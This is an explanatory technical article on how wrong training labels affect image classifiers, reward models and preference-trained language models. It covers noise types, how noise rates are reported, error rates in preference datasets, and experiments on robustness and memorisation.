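# How much label noise degrades classifiers, reward models and the language models trained on them

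## What is label noise, and how is the harm it does measured?

Label noise means wrong labels in a machine-learning model's training data. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "cat" for a photograph or "the first reply is better" for two replies from a chatbot. People supply many of these labels, and other AI models supply a growing share. Both make mistakes, and ordinary training treats a wrong label the same as a correct one.

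A model trained on data with a fifth of its labels wrong can get fewer than a fifth of its own answers wrong, because errors without a pattern tend to cancel out over many examples. It can also learn the errors. The outcome depends on the kind of error, the amount of data and the training method, and researchers have measured it in settings from image recognition to chatbots. Comparing their results takes care, because "20% noise" can mean different amounts of noise in different papers.

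### Learning from labels and from preferences

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It gives each class a probability, and training adjusts the model to lower a loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labelled class. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", training raises the probability the model gives to "dog" for that photograph.

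Chatbots need a different sort of label, since most requests have no single right reply. Developers collect preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better response as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". They use many such pairs to train a reward model to score any response. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model, called the policy in this role, to produce responses that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

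A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the scores to the labels. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / [exp r(A) + exp r(B)] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other. Only the gap counts. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the average over all pairs of

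loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin, and reversing a label changes its sign. Suppose the model scores the better response two points higher. The loss is then 0.13 with the correct label and 2.13 with the reversed one. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has size 0.12 with the correct label and 0.88 with the reversed one, so at this point in training one reversed pair cancels the effect of about seven correct ones.

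Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual goal of the reinforcement-learning stage: maximise the reward, minus a penalty of strength β for drifting away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it was before preference training. The policy that best meets this goal has a known form,

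π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y the response, and Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The constant Z(x) is very hard to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference that the Bradley–Terry formula uses. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

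DPO loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] ).

Training on a preference pair raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. As in the reward model's loss, a pair gets more weight the more strongly the policy's implied scores contradict its label. A pair with a reversed label therefore pushes the policy directly towards the worse response.

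### Kinds of wrong label

Researchers classify label noise by what the probability of an error depends on. In symmetric noise, every example is equally likely to be mislabeled, and a mislabeled example is equally likely to receive any of the wrong classes. For instance, an annotator's misclicks might change "cat" to "truck" as often as to "dog". With K classes and noise rate η, in the notation of *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025), an example keeps its true label with probability 1 − η and receives each of the other labels with probability η/(K − 1).

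With class-conditional noise, the error rate depends only on the true class. Labellers might label 20% of wolves as dogs but only 2% of dogs as wolves, whether or not the picture is sharp. With instance-dependent noise, the rate also depends on the individual example, so a blurred photo of a wolf is mislabelled more often than a sharp one. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) treats instance-dependent noise as the natural case, because hard, ambiguous or degraded examples are mislabelled more often.

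Label noise in preference data very likely depends on the example too. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) simulate this kind of noise in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. Their artificial labeller picks the better of two responses with probability σ(d/γ), where d is the true difference in quality and a larger γ makes the labeller more erratic. At γ = 1, it mislabels a pair with a difference of 0.2 45% of the time, and a pair with a difference of 4 less than 2% of the time.

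This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, so the standard loss already accounts for labellers who sometimes choose the worse of two similar responses. It doesn't account for careless mistakes, which also happen on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues accounted for these by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random, however large the difference.

The last kind is systematic error, in which the wrong labels follow a rule that a model could learn. For example, if a labeller picks the longer answer whenever both look acceptable, the reward model can lower its loss by giving longer answers higher scores, and collecting more labels from the same person only reinforces that rule. Human judgements do contain biases of this sort.

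### Why noise rates from different papers do not compare

Suppose a researcher replaces half of the labels in a two-class dataset with the results of coin tosses. Half of the tosses match the original label, so only 25% of the labels end up reversed, but the researcher may still report "50% noise". According to *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026), replacing a share p of the labels at random among C classes produces a true noise rate of (C − 1)p/C. With ten classes, p = 50% means 45% wrong labels, and with a thousand classes the two figures are nearly equal. The choice between them therefore matters most for two-way labels, such as preference pairs. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random, which amounts to a flip rate of 5%.

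Both conventions are widely used, as *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (2020) notes for image datasets, but they give 100% noise very different meanings. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a study of reward models, "100% random noise" means that the labels carry no information, and the trained models score 53% and 45% on two benchmarks where guessing gives 50%. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), a noise level of 1.0 means that every preference label is reversed. These labels keep all the original information, since anyone who knew of the reversal could undo it. Two-way labels carry no information when the flip rate is 50%.

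Errors already in the data cause a second discrepancy. In most experiments, researchers take a published dataset, treat its labels as correct, and flip some of them. Suppose 25% of the labels are already wrong and the researchers flip a random 20% of all labels. The flips correct a fifth of the old errors, which leaves 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% of the dataset wrong, and spoil a fifth of the correct labels, which adds 0.75 × 0.2 = 15%. The total is 35%, but the reported noise rate will be 20%.

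The combined effect of independent sources of error, at any flip rates, can be found by multiplying their values of 1 − 2ε, where ε is the flip rate. This quantity is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for coin tosses. Here 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which again gives a combined ε of 35%.

*PLC-DPO* (2026) flips the labels on up to 30% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large dataset with labels derived from AI ratings, and otherwise uses the labels as provided. Estimates of the errors already in UltraFeedback range from 6% to 30%, so even the "0%" baseline contains wrong labels, and at the highest setting anywhere from 32% to 42% of the labels could be wrong. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by training a large "gold" reward model and treating its labels as correct. Their noise rates are exact, but only relative to that model's labels.

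### What researchers measure

The most common measure is accuracy on clean test labels, which is how often the trained model gives the correct answer on examples kept out of training. For a reward model, this is the share of test pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. Researchers who inject noise normally leave the test labels unchanged, as Pan and colleagues did.

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it doesn't reflect changes in the reward margin, which is the gap between the two scores. If noise shrinks every margin from 3 to 0.3, accuracy stays the same, but the model's implied confidence drops from 95% to 57%. A policy trained on those scores would get a much weaker signal about which responses to prefer.

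Calibration is how closely such confidence matches actual success. Of all the comparisons on which a model gives 70%, about 70% should go the way it predicted. The expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and actual success. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) point out in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that if a test on preference pairs always puts the chosen response first, every prediction above 50% is automatically correct. They enter each pair in both orders to get a meaningful figure.

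To evaluate the trained language model's responses, which the measures above do not cover, researchers use the win rate, the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a comparison model's. Gao and colleagues use the gold reward model as the judge and the model as it was before preference training as the comparison, so a win rate of 50% means that preference training produced no improvement. A win rate does not measure how much better the preferred responses are. It also depends on the judge and the comparison model, so the same win rate in two papers may not mean the same quality.

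All of this assumes that the test labels are correct. Suppose a reward model has a true accuracy of 80%, but random errors have reversed a quarter of the test labels. Its answers are marked correct when they are right and the label is correct (0.8 × 0.75 = 60%), or when they are wrong and the label is reversed (0.2 × 0.25 = 5%), so its measured accuracy is 65%. A perfect model would score 75%. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 70%, so its real lead of ten points over the first model would look like five, and detecting it would take roughly four times as many test examples.

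Random errors in test labels preserve the order of the models, but systematic errors can change it. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark for code-writing models, reviews the evidence from image recognition, where Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten popular test sets, including 6% in the ImageNet validation set. Correcting the labels did not change model rankings on the full ImageNet test. But when the share of originally mislabelled images in the test was raised by six percentage points, the small network ResNet-18 outperformed the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. Larger networks had reproduced more of the systematic errors in their training labels, and the original test labels contained the same errors, so those wrong answers had been scored as correct.

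### How common wrong labels are in preference data

The true preferences are unknown, so every estimate compares the labels with judgments from another source. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that contradict a trained model's predictions. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) checked whether an independent reward model scores the chosen response higher. *RLTHF* (2025) also used a reward model, counting the pairs where it disagreed with the label. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge pairs from a test set. The estimates differ widely, even for the same dataset.

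| Dataset | Flagged by Cleanlab, in Pan and colleagues | Contradicted by another model |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.4% | – |
| HelpSteer | 3.6% | 20–30%, *When Data is the Algorithm* |
| UltraFeedback | 6.1% | 20–30%, *When Data is the Algorithm* |
| HH-RLHF | 39.0% | 25%, *RLTHF*; 18% of random test pairs, *First-Order In-Context Shapley* |
| SHP | 47.8% | – |
| TL;DR | – | 20%, *RLTHF* |

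The 39% estimate for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness, is probably too high. Pan and colleagues list 321,600 samples, nearly twice the 169,000 pairs in the dataset, so Cleanlab seems to have classified single responses as good or bad. A response can be the better one in its own pair and still be worse than the rejected response in another, so Cleanlab could flag a correct label as an error.

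An error rate of roughly 15–25% looks more plausible for HH-RLHF. *RLTHF* offers some support, because reversing the 25% of labels that its reward model rejected led to a larger improvement from DPO than the original labels did. This suggests that more than half of the reversals were right, which would put the true error rate above 12.5%, provided the win rate tracks label quality.

AI judges are themselves unreliable, though. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Gemini confirmed 191 label errors in the test set. When two other language models reviewed the pairs, at least two of the three judges confirmed only 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38. Papers also differ on which labels they treat as wrong when AI and human labels disagree. Gao and colleagues, who put the noise in typical preference data at 20–40%, count a disagreement of roughly 28–30% on Anthropic's data as noise in the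 AI labels. *RLTHF* treats a similar disagreement as noise in the human labels.

Careful labelling can be far more accurate. For *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), doctoral students in language processing rechecked 50 items from the benchmark RewardBench, chosen because the best reward models failed them most often. The students' majority vote matched the official label on 98% of the items. By contrast, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* that human preferences about a simulated robot hand contradicted the task's true reward in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in another. Random choices would contradict it about half the time, so unless the samples were very small, those people were judging by something other than the reward.

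### Disagreement is not the same as error

Many quoted noise rates are rates of disagreement between annotators. Shen and colleagues, for example, cite 73% agreement for general instruction tasks. Two annotators who each err independently on 16% of pairs will disagree on 27% of them, so 73% agreement does not imply 27% noise, even if every disagreement came from a mistake.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets with several annotators per pair and found that preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. In the samples they read, over 75% of the disagreements involved taste or ambiguity, where neither annotator had made a mistake. Response length played a part in about 40% and unclear prompts in about 20%. Factual errors or broken output in a response played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of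 the HelpSteer2 cases. These percentages overlap because a disagreement often had more than one cause.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) reserves the word noise for variation that hides a true label, such as variation caused by lapses of attention or confusing guidelines. It treats disagreement that stems from people's beliefs and experience as signal that should be recorded. This distinction is hard to apply to any single label, partly because people are not consistent with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores each annotator gave to similar prompts. The typical annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of the similar pairs they had rated in the PRISM dataset, and on about a third in PluriHarms. If a person has no settled preference between two responses, the pair has no correct label, so a flip rate for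 it has no clear meaning.

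## Why can a classifier learn when most of its labels are wrong?

Image classifiers have learned from labels far less accurate than those in typical preference data. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on images whose wrong labels outnumbered the correct ones by up to eight to one, and the networks still classified most new images correctly. This is possible mainly because, when errors are spread evenly across many classes, the correct label can be rare and still be more common than any single wrong one.

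### Diluting correct labels with random ones

Rolnick and colleagues took a set of correctly labelled images, added α images with random labels for each one, and trained networks on the mixture. The random labels were drawn evenly from all the classes. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). The test labels contained no added noise. The table shows the heaviest noise they tried on each dataset, with the accuracy of the best network.

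| Dataset | α | Labels naming the correct class | Labels naming each wrong class | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 70% (top-5) |

Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the network's five best guesses.

On MNIST, one of every 101 labels is correct by design and the other 100 are random. On average, ten of the random labels fall on each digit, including the correct one, so the correct digit gets 11 labels and each wrong digit gets 10. About 89% of the labels are therefore wrong, but the correct digit is still the most common label. On ImageNet, the correct class has a far larger lead because the random labels are spread over a thousand classes.

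How well a network tolerated wrong labels depended heavily on its type. With 100 random labels for each clean one on MNIST, a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached only 40% accuracy. Networks with hidden layers lost accuracy more slowly as noise increased, and a four-layer convolutional network did best. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer residual network tolerated noise better than convolutional networks with four or six layers.

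Most earlier studies had added noise by replacing correct labels, so more noise also meant fewer correct examples. Dilution keeps the number of correct examples fixed. Randomising 100 out of every 101 labels in MNIST's training set of 60,000 images would leave only about 600 certain to keep their original label. Diluting the same set at α = 100 keeps all 60,000 and adds six million random labels. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples did more damage than adding wrong ones, so their 91% does not mean that a classifier could learn as well from a dataset of ordinary size with the same proportion of noise.

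They did not have six million extra images, so they reused the ones they had, giving each image its correct label once and a random label every other time. To test whether reusing images mattered, they compared reused images with new ones on a smaller set with 2,500 clean labels, and the results were almost identical.

Mislabelled images did less harm when they came from outside the dataset. Adding images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes, and giving them random CIFAR-10 labels lowered a six-layer network's accuracy about half as much as adding mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. Adding visual static with random labels had no noticeable effect. A wrong label on a picture of a cat interferes with what the network learns about cats, but static looks so little like the test images that its labels hardly affect how the network classifies them.

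### The threshold for symmetric noise

With K classes and symmetric noise at rate η, the correct label is more likely than any single wrong one if

1 − η > η/(K − 1), which simplifies to η < (K − 1)/K.

The limit is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand. Dilution can approach this limit but never reach it. The share of wrong labels is (K − 1)/K × α/(1 + α), and α/(1 + α) is below 1 for any finite α.

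The same condition covers ambiguous images, where even a perfect observer would be unsure of the class. If p is the true probability that an image belongs to a given class, the probability that its noisy label names that class is

q = η/(K − 1) + [1 − ηK/(K − 1)] × p.

Below the threshold, the bracket is positive, so a class with a higher p also has a higher q. Noise pulls the probabilities closer together without changing their order. With two classes, the bracket is 1 − 2ε, the same factor that measures how much information flipped labels retain.

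Random flips preserve the order of whole classifiers too. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the short proof, which goes back to Angluin and Laird in 1988. A classifier disagrees with a noisy label either because the classifier is wrong and the label is right, or the other way round. Adding the two cases gives

disagreement with noisy labels = ε + (1 − 2ε) × true error.

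At a flip rate of 40%, a classifier with a true error of 10% disagrees with 42% of the noisy labels, and one with a true error of 20% disagrees with 44%. The gap shrinks from ten points to two, but the better classifier still has the lower error, so a developer with enough data can choose between models using noisy labels. However, *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that this ranking is guaranteed for all datasets and all pairs of classifiers only when the noise is symmetric, has the same rate everywhere and stays below the threshold.

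### From probabilities to trained networks

A real network has to estimate the label probabilities from a finite sample, and its estimates could be poor. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, as the training set grows without limit, the error of some networks on clean data still approaches the Bayes error, the lowest that any classifier could achieve. The theorem applies to symmetric noise with a rate below (K − 1)/K. It also assumes that the network's estimates are L1-consistent, meaning that the average absolute difference between the estimated and actual noisy-label probabilities shrinks to zero as the training set grows. The developer does not need to know the noise rate or correct for it.

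The theorem depends mostly on consistency, which Priebe and colleagues take from earlier proofs. Those proofs cover certain networks with fewer parameters than training examples. They also cover some with more, provided that the starting weights, step size and number of training steps meet particular conditions, which networks trained in the usual way may not meet. The theorem also doesn't specify how much data is enough. Still, it covers much higher noise rates than a previous guarantee for networks that stop training early, which applied only up to a noise rate of 1/(4(K − 1)), or less than 3% for ten classes.

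Their experiments suggest the conditions are stricter than necessary. They trained ordinary convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without enforcing consistency, and accuracy fell very slowly until the noise rate approached 90%. They made only three passes through MNIST and ten through CIFAR-10, which probably left the networks little time to memorise individual wrong labels.

### How many labels it takes

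In a small sample, a wrong label can be the most common one by chance. *Robust Loss Functions for Training Decision Trees with Noisy Labels* (2023) puts a limit on that risk. Given n examples of the same class, the correct label remains the most common with a probability of at least

1 − (K − 1) × e^(−nγ²/2),

where γ is the gap between the expected share of the correct label and that of any wrong label. Under dilution, the gap is 1/(1 + α). For ten classes and α = 10, the formula guarantees 95% reliability with about 1,300 labels. At α = 100 it requires about 106,000. The bound is cautious, and fewer labels would often do.

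The network trained on diluted MNIST must have pooled labels across images. Each image appeared about 101 times, and on average its correct label appeared only once more than each wrong label. Chance moves each count up or down by about three, so for a typical image some wrong digit was the most frequent label. The network could not have learned the correct answers from each image's labels separately. But if it recognised what different images of a "7" have in common, it could combine their labels, and the full training set would supply about 600,000 labels per digit.

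Rolnick and colleagues found that networks need more clean labels as noise increases. A convolutional network needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST with 10 random labels per clean label (α = 10), and about 10,000 at α = 50. Including the random labels, the training sets had 22,000 and 510,000 examples. Five times as much noise per clean label therefore required five times as many clean labels, but 23 times as many labels overall. Once a network had enough data, its accuracy soon levelled off, and networks at different noise levels reached similar accuracy. An 18-layer residual network on ImageNet showed a similar pattern.

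These figures fit the formula well. Detecting a gap of γ takes a number of labels proportional to 1/γ², which here is (1 + α)². Going from α = 10 to α = 50 should therefore multiply the total by (51/11)², or 21.5, and the measured increase was 23-fold. Because the total is 1 + α times the number of clean labels, the number of clean labels needed should grow in proportion to 1 + α. Rolnick and colleagues found that it grew slightly faster than linearly with α. Thresholds read off a curve are too imprecise to expect such a close match, but Diochnos also derives a square law for binary labels, with a sample-size bound proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε)².

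### How training picks up a weak signal

Networks learn in small steps, each based on a batch of examples. At α = 100, a batch of 128 contains on average only 1.3 examples from the clean set, so it is not obvious that the steps improve the network.

Rolnick and colleagues proposed that the random labels mostly cancel out. Random labels push the network towards every class about equally often, while the correct labels for a given kind of image all push the same way. The signal from the correct labels grows in proportion to the batch size, but the noise left over from the random labels grows only with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large has twice the ratio of signal to noise. In their experiments with batches of 32 to 256 on MNIST, larger batches gave higher accuracy under noise.

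They also simulated an infinitely large batch, in which the cancellation is perfect. For this they trained on clean labels but changed the loss to the average that the random labels would have produced:

loss = −log ŷ(correct) − (α/K) × Σ log ŷ(k),

where ŷ(k) is the probability the network gives to class k, and the sum runs over all K classes. The second term pulls the network towards giving every class the same probability. Accuracy did not fall as α increased. In this setting, then, the damage from real noisy labels came from chance variation between batches, since their average effect was harmless.

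That average effect does change the network's confidence. The loss is lowest when the network gives the correct class a probability of (1 + α/K)/(1 + α). For MNIST at α = 100 this is 11/101, the same as the share of correct labels. A network that reached this minimum would choose the right digit with a confidence of about 11%. Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN Depends on its Concentration*, observed this effect at lower noise levels. When 30% of the labels in CIFAR-10 were replaced at random, their networks typically gave the correct class a probability of about 73% and each other class about 3%, which matches the label frequencies.

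A lower learning rate also helps. Each batch then changes the network less, so the final network depends on the average of many batches. Rolnick and colleagues found that the best learning rate fell as noise increased. On CIFAR-10, a rate of 1 worked best with clean labels but made training unstable with noisy ones. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) derives the same tendency in a simplified mathematical model, where a smaller learning rate averages over more labels. The accuracies in the 2017 experiment come from the best of several learning rates at each noise level, so a developer who kept the settings for clean data could get considerably lower accuracy.

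### Errors that favour one class

Real labellers confuse some classes more than others. Rolnick and colleagues tested the effect of such uneven noise on MNIST, with 20 noisy labels per clean one and a parameter δ that controlled the unevenness. At δ = 0 all wrong digits were equally common, and at δ = 1 the most common wrong digit was as frequent as the correct one. In separate runs, they favoured the wrong digits that networks most often confuse with the correct one, those they least often confuse with it, or random ones. Accuracy stayed close to its level under even noise until δ was nearly 1, and the choice of favoured digits made little difference.

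Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) explain in *Label Noise* that if every image has one unambiguous class, the best classifier remains the best under any noise that leaves the correct label the most likely one for each image. Few MNIST digits are ambiguous, which helps explain why a classifier can learn from MNIST even when most of its labels are wrong. For this to hold on every possible dataset, including those with ambiguous examples, the errors on each example must be spread evenly across all the wrong classes.

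Suppose a smudged digit is a "1" in 55% of cases and a "7" in 45%. Labellers mistake 20% of all 1s for 7s but never mistake 7s for 1s. Such a digit then gets the label "1" in only 44% of cases, so a classifier that learns the labels perfectly will predict "7". If labellers had made both mistakes at a rate of 20%, "1" would still lead with 53%. Priebe and colleagues cite a formula for how much this imbalance can increase a classifier's error in two-class problems. If 20% of the labels are wrong in one class and none are wrong in the other, the classifier's error can be about 1.67 times the lowest possible error, even with unlimited data. If the classes are perfectly separable, the lowest possible error is zero and the imbalance adds no error.

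When all the mislabeled examples in a class get the same wrong label, the limit drops to 50% however many classes there are, because above that the wrong label is more common than the correct one. Experiments by Priebe and colleagues and by Drory and colleagues agree with this limit.

Errors can also cluster on particular images. Drory and colleagues found that a network tends to give a new image the most common label among similar training images. When they changed 20% of the labels in MNIST by giving whole clusters of similar images the same wrong label, accuracy dropped to about 80%, whereas the same amount of randomly spread noise left it near 100%. Within an affected cluster, the correct label was no longer the most common, although it still was among all images of that digit.

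Human errors on simple photographs seem to be spread out enough for a classifier to learn. One set of human labels for CIFAR-10 is wrong on 40% of the images, but Zhu and colleagues estimated that the most likely label is wrong for at most about 4%. A linear classifier they trained on these labels, using image features from the pretrained model DINOv2, reached 95.7% accuracy.

### Results on datasets of fixed size

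Developers usually have a fixed number of examples, some of them mislabelled. Khan and Misri (2026) ran a small test of this situation in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. Unlike the 2017 experiment, their test used text and replaced labels instead of diluting them. They fine-tuned a pretrained language encoder to choose among named options, such as which department should handle a customer's message, using 2,818 examples written and labelled by an AI model. Accuracy was 86.9% with the original labels. Symmetric noise of 10% made no detectable difference, but 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 points and 40% lowered it by 8.7.

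All these noise rates are far below the threshold, so the losses reflect the limited data and how the encoder learned from it. With 20% noise, about 2,270 examples kept their original labels, but the encoder did only as well as it would have with roughly 1,100 clean examples. That estimate rests on a single training run and a fitted curve, but it suggests that the wrong labels did harm beyond reducing the number of correct ones. A simple classifier based on word and character patterns lost 19.5 points at 40% noise, more than twice as much as the encoder.

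Uneven noise also mattered more than it had on MNIST. When Khan and Misri moved 20% of the labels to the option that the encoder most often confused with the correct one, accuracy fell by 7.4 points. On a question with twelve options, 20% symmetric noise puts under 2% of the labels on each wrong option, so the correct option leads by 78 points. Putting all the errors on one option cuts the lead to 60 points. A smaller lead takes more data to detect, though the similarity of the two options may also have contributed to the drop in accuracy.

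Larger networks are also not always more robust. When Zhu and colleagues trained a 50-layer residual network end to end on CIFAR images with noisy labels, its accuracy fell as the noise increased, while linear classifiers on pretrained features lost almost none. The most-likely-label argument applies equally to both, but it assumes that a model learns what similar examples have in common. A large network can also memorise each image's wrong label. According to *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025), this happens late in training.

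## When does a network memorise the wrong labels?

A network memorises wrong labels when it is large enough to tell individual training examples apart and is trained for long enough. Most image classifiers are large enough, so the harm from wrong labels depends largely on the length of training. In the first passes through the data, a network learns what images of the same class have in common, and it often predicts the correct class even for mislabelled images. If training continues, it fits the wrong labels one by one, and its accuracy on new images usually falls.

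### Fitting labels that carry no information

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) measured how much a network can memorise when there is nothing else to learn. They gave every training image a random label that stayed fixed throughout training, then trained standard networks with the same settings as for the true labels. The table shows their results without regularisation (techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely).

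| Network and dataset | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception network, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Network with three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.5% | 59.8% | 95.2% | 0.1% |

Networks trained on random labels fitted nearly all of them, although test accuracy was no better than guessing. Training took longer than with true labels, but only by a small constant factor. Regularisation did not reliably prevent memorisation. Even with two common regularisation techniques, the ImageNet network fitted 91% of its random labels.

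Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d input values each. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images of 2,352 values each, that is about 102,000 weights, while the small Inception network had 1.6 million.

These results are consistent with Rolnick and colleagues' finding that networks can learn from diluted labels. Dilution always leaves the correct class slightly more common than any other, so "cat" is still the most frequent label among pictures of cats. If every label is random, no class is more common than another among those pictures, and the labels contain nothing to learn.

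When Zhang and colleagues randomised some of the CIFAR-10 labels, test error rose steadily with the share they randomised, even though the correct class stayed the most common. Their networks had fitted every training label, right or wrong. Dilution made this harder because each image appeared many times with conflicting labels, and a network that gives one answer per image cannot fit them all. Dilution also left all the correct labels in place.

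### Shared patterns first, individual labels later

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tracked accuracy during training. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training labels, then fell as they fitted the rest. Arpit and colleagues also counted the held-out images whose predicted class would change if their pixels were altered slightly. That count rose sharply once a network began to fit the noise, which suggests that the boundaries between its classes were bending around individual images.

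This order comes from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, as *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) explains. Each example pulls the network towards its label with a strength of one minus the probability the network already gives that label. Suppose 40% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong and the errors are spread evenly.

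At the start of training, the network gives every class a probability of about 10%, so each label, right or wrong, produces a gradient of about 0.9 towards a higher score for its class. Of the cat pictures, 60% are labelled "cat" and only about 4% are given each of the other labels. The network therefore learns to answer "cat" for all of them, including the mislabelled ones.

This continues until the network gives "cat" a probability of about 60%. The correct labels then push that probability up with a combined strength of 0.6 × 0.4, and the wrong labels push it down with an equal strength of 0.4 × 0.6, so the network can't reduce the loss any further using the features that all cats share.

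The loss is still 0.5 for a correctly labelled picture of a cat and 3.1 for a mislabelled one. The network can reduce it only by using details that distinguish one picture from another. The pull of each correct label has dropped to 0.4 and that of each wrong label has risen to 0.96, so the mislabelled pictures have a disproportionate influence on what the network learns next.

Liu and colleagues observed both phases in a 34-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped. The network first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images and later reproduced their wrong labels. They also proved that a linear classifier goes through the same phases when it separates two tight clusters of points and has nearly as many input dimensions as training examples. Memorisation is therefore not limited to deep networks. In the linear model, the proven minimum length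 of the early phase, measured in training steps, is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so halving the rate roughly doubles that minimum.

Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made networks slower to fit random labels while barely reducing accuracy on real ones. Some loss functions are designed to have the same effect by reducing the influence of wrong labels.

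### Accuracy over the course of training

An epoch is one pass through the training data, and early stopping means ending training before accuracy on held-out data starts to fall. *DivideMix* (2020), a paper on training with noisy labels, shows how much early stopping can matter. For ordinary cross-entropy training on CIFAR-10, it reports the best test accuracy in any epoch and the average over the last ten epochs. The noise comes from replacing some labels at random, so a tenth of the replaced labels are correct by chance.

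| Labels replaced | Labels actually wrong | Best accuracy | Final accuracy | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 86.8% | 82.7% | 17.3% |
| 50% | 45% | 79.4% | 57.9% | 42.1% |
| 80% | 72% | 62.9% | 26.1% | 73.9% |
| 90% | 81% | 42.7% | 16.8% | 83.2% |

With half of the labels replaced, accuracy fell 21.5 points between the best epoch and the end of training. At every noise level, the final error was within three points of the share of wrong labels, while the error at the best epoch was far lower. The best-epoch accuracies are slightly too high because the epoch was chosen using the test set.

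Early stopping does not always help as much. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, replacing 20% of the labels gave a best accuracy of 62.0% and a final accuracy of 61.8%. With 50% replaced, the figures were 46.7% and 37.3%.

If the noise is symmetric, a developer can also see the decline on noisy held-out labels. With 45% of the labels wrong, the fall in true accuracy from 79.4% to 57.9% would appear as a fall in agreement with the noisy labels from about 45% to 34%. Training accuracy above 55% also means that the network has fitted some of the wrong labels, because a classifier that always predicted the true class would match only 55% of the training labels.

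### How much harm complete memorisation does

Fitting every wrong label does not necessarily ruin a model. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify training methods by the test error they approach as the amount of noisy training data grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if this limiting error is the lowest that any classifier could achieve, catastrophic if it equals that of random guessing (1 − 1/K for K equally common classes), and tempered if it falls in between.

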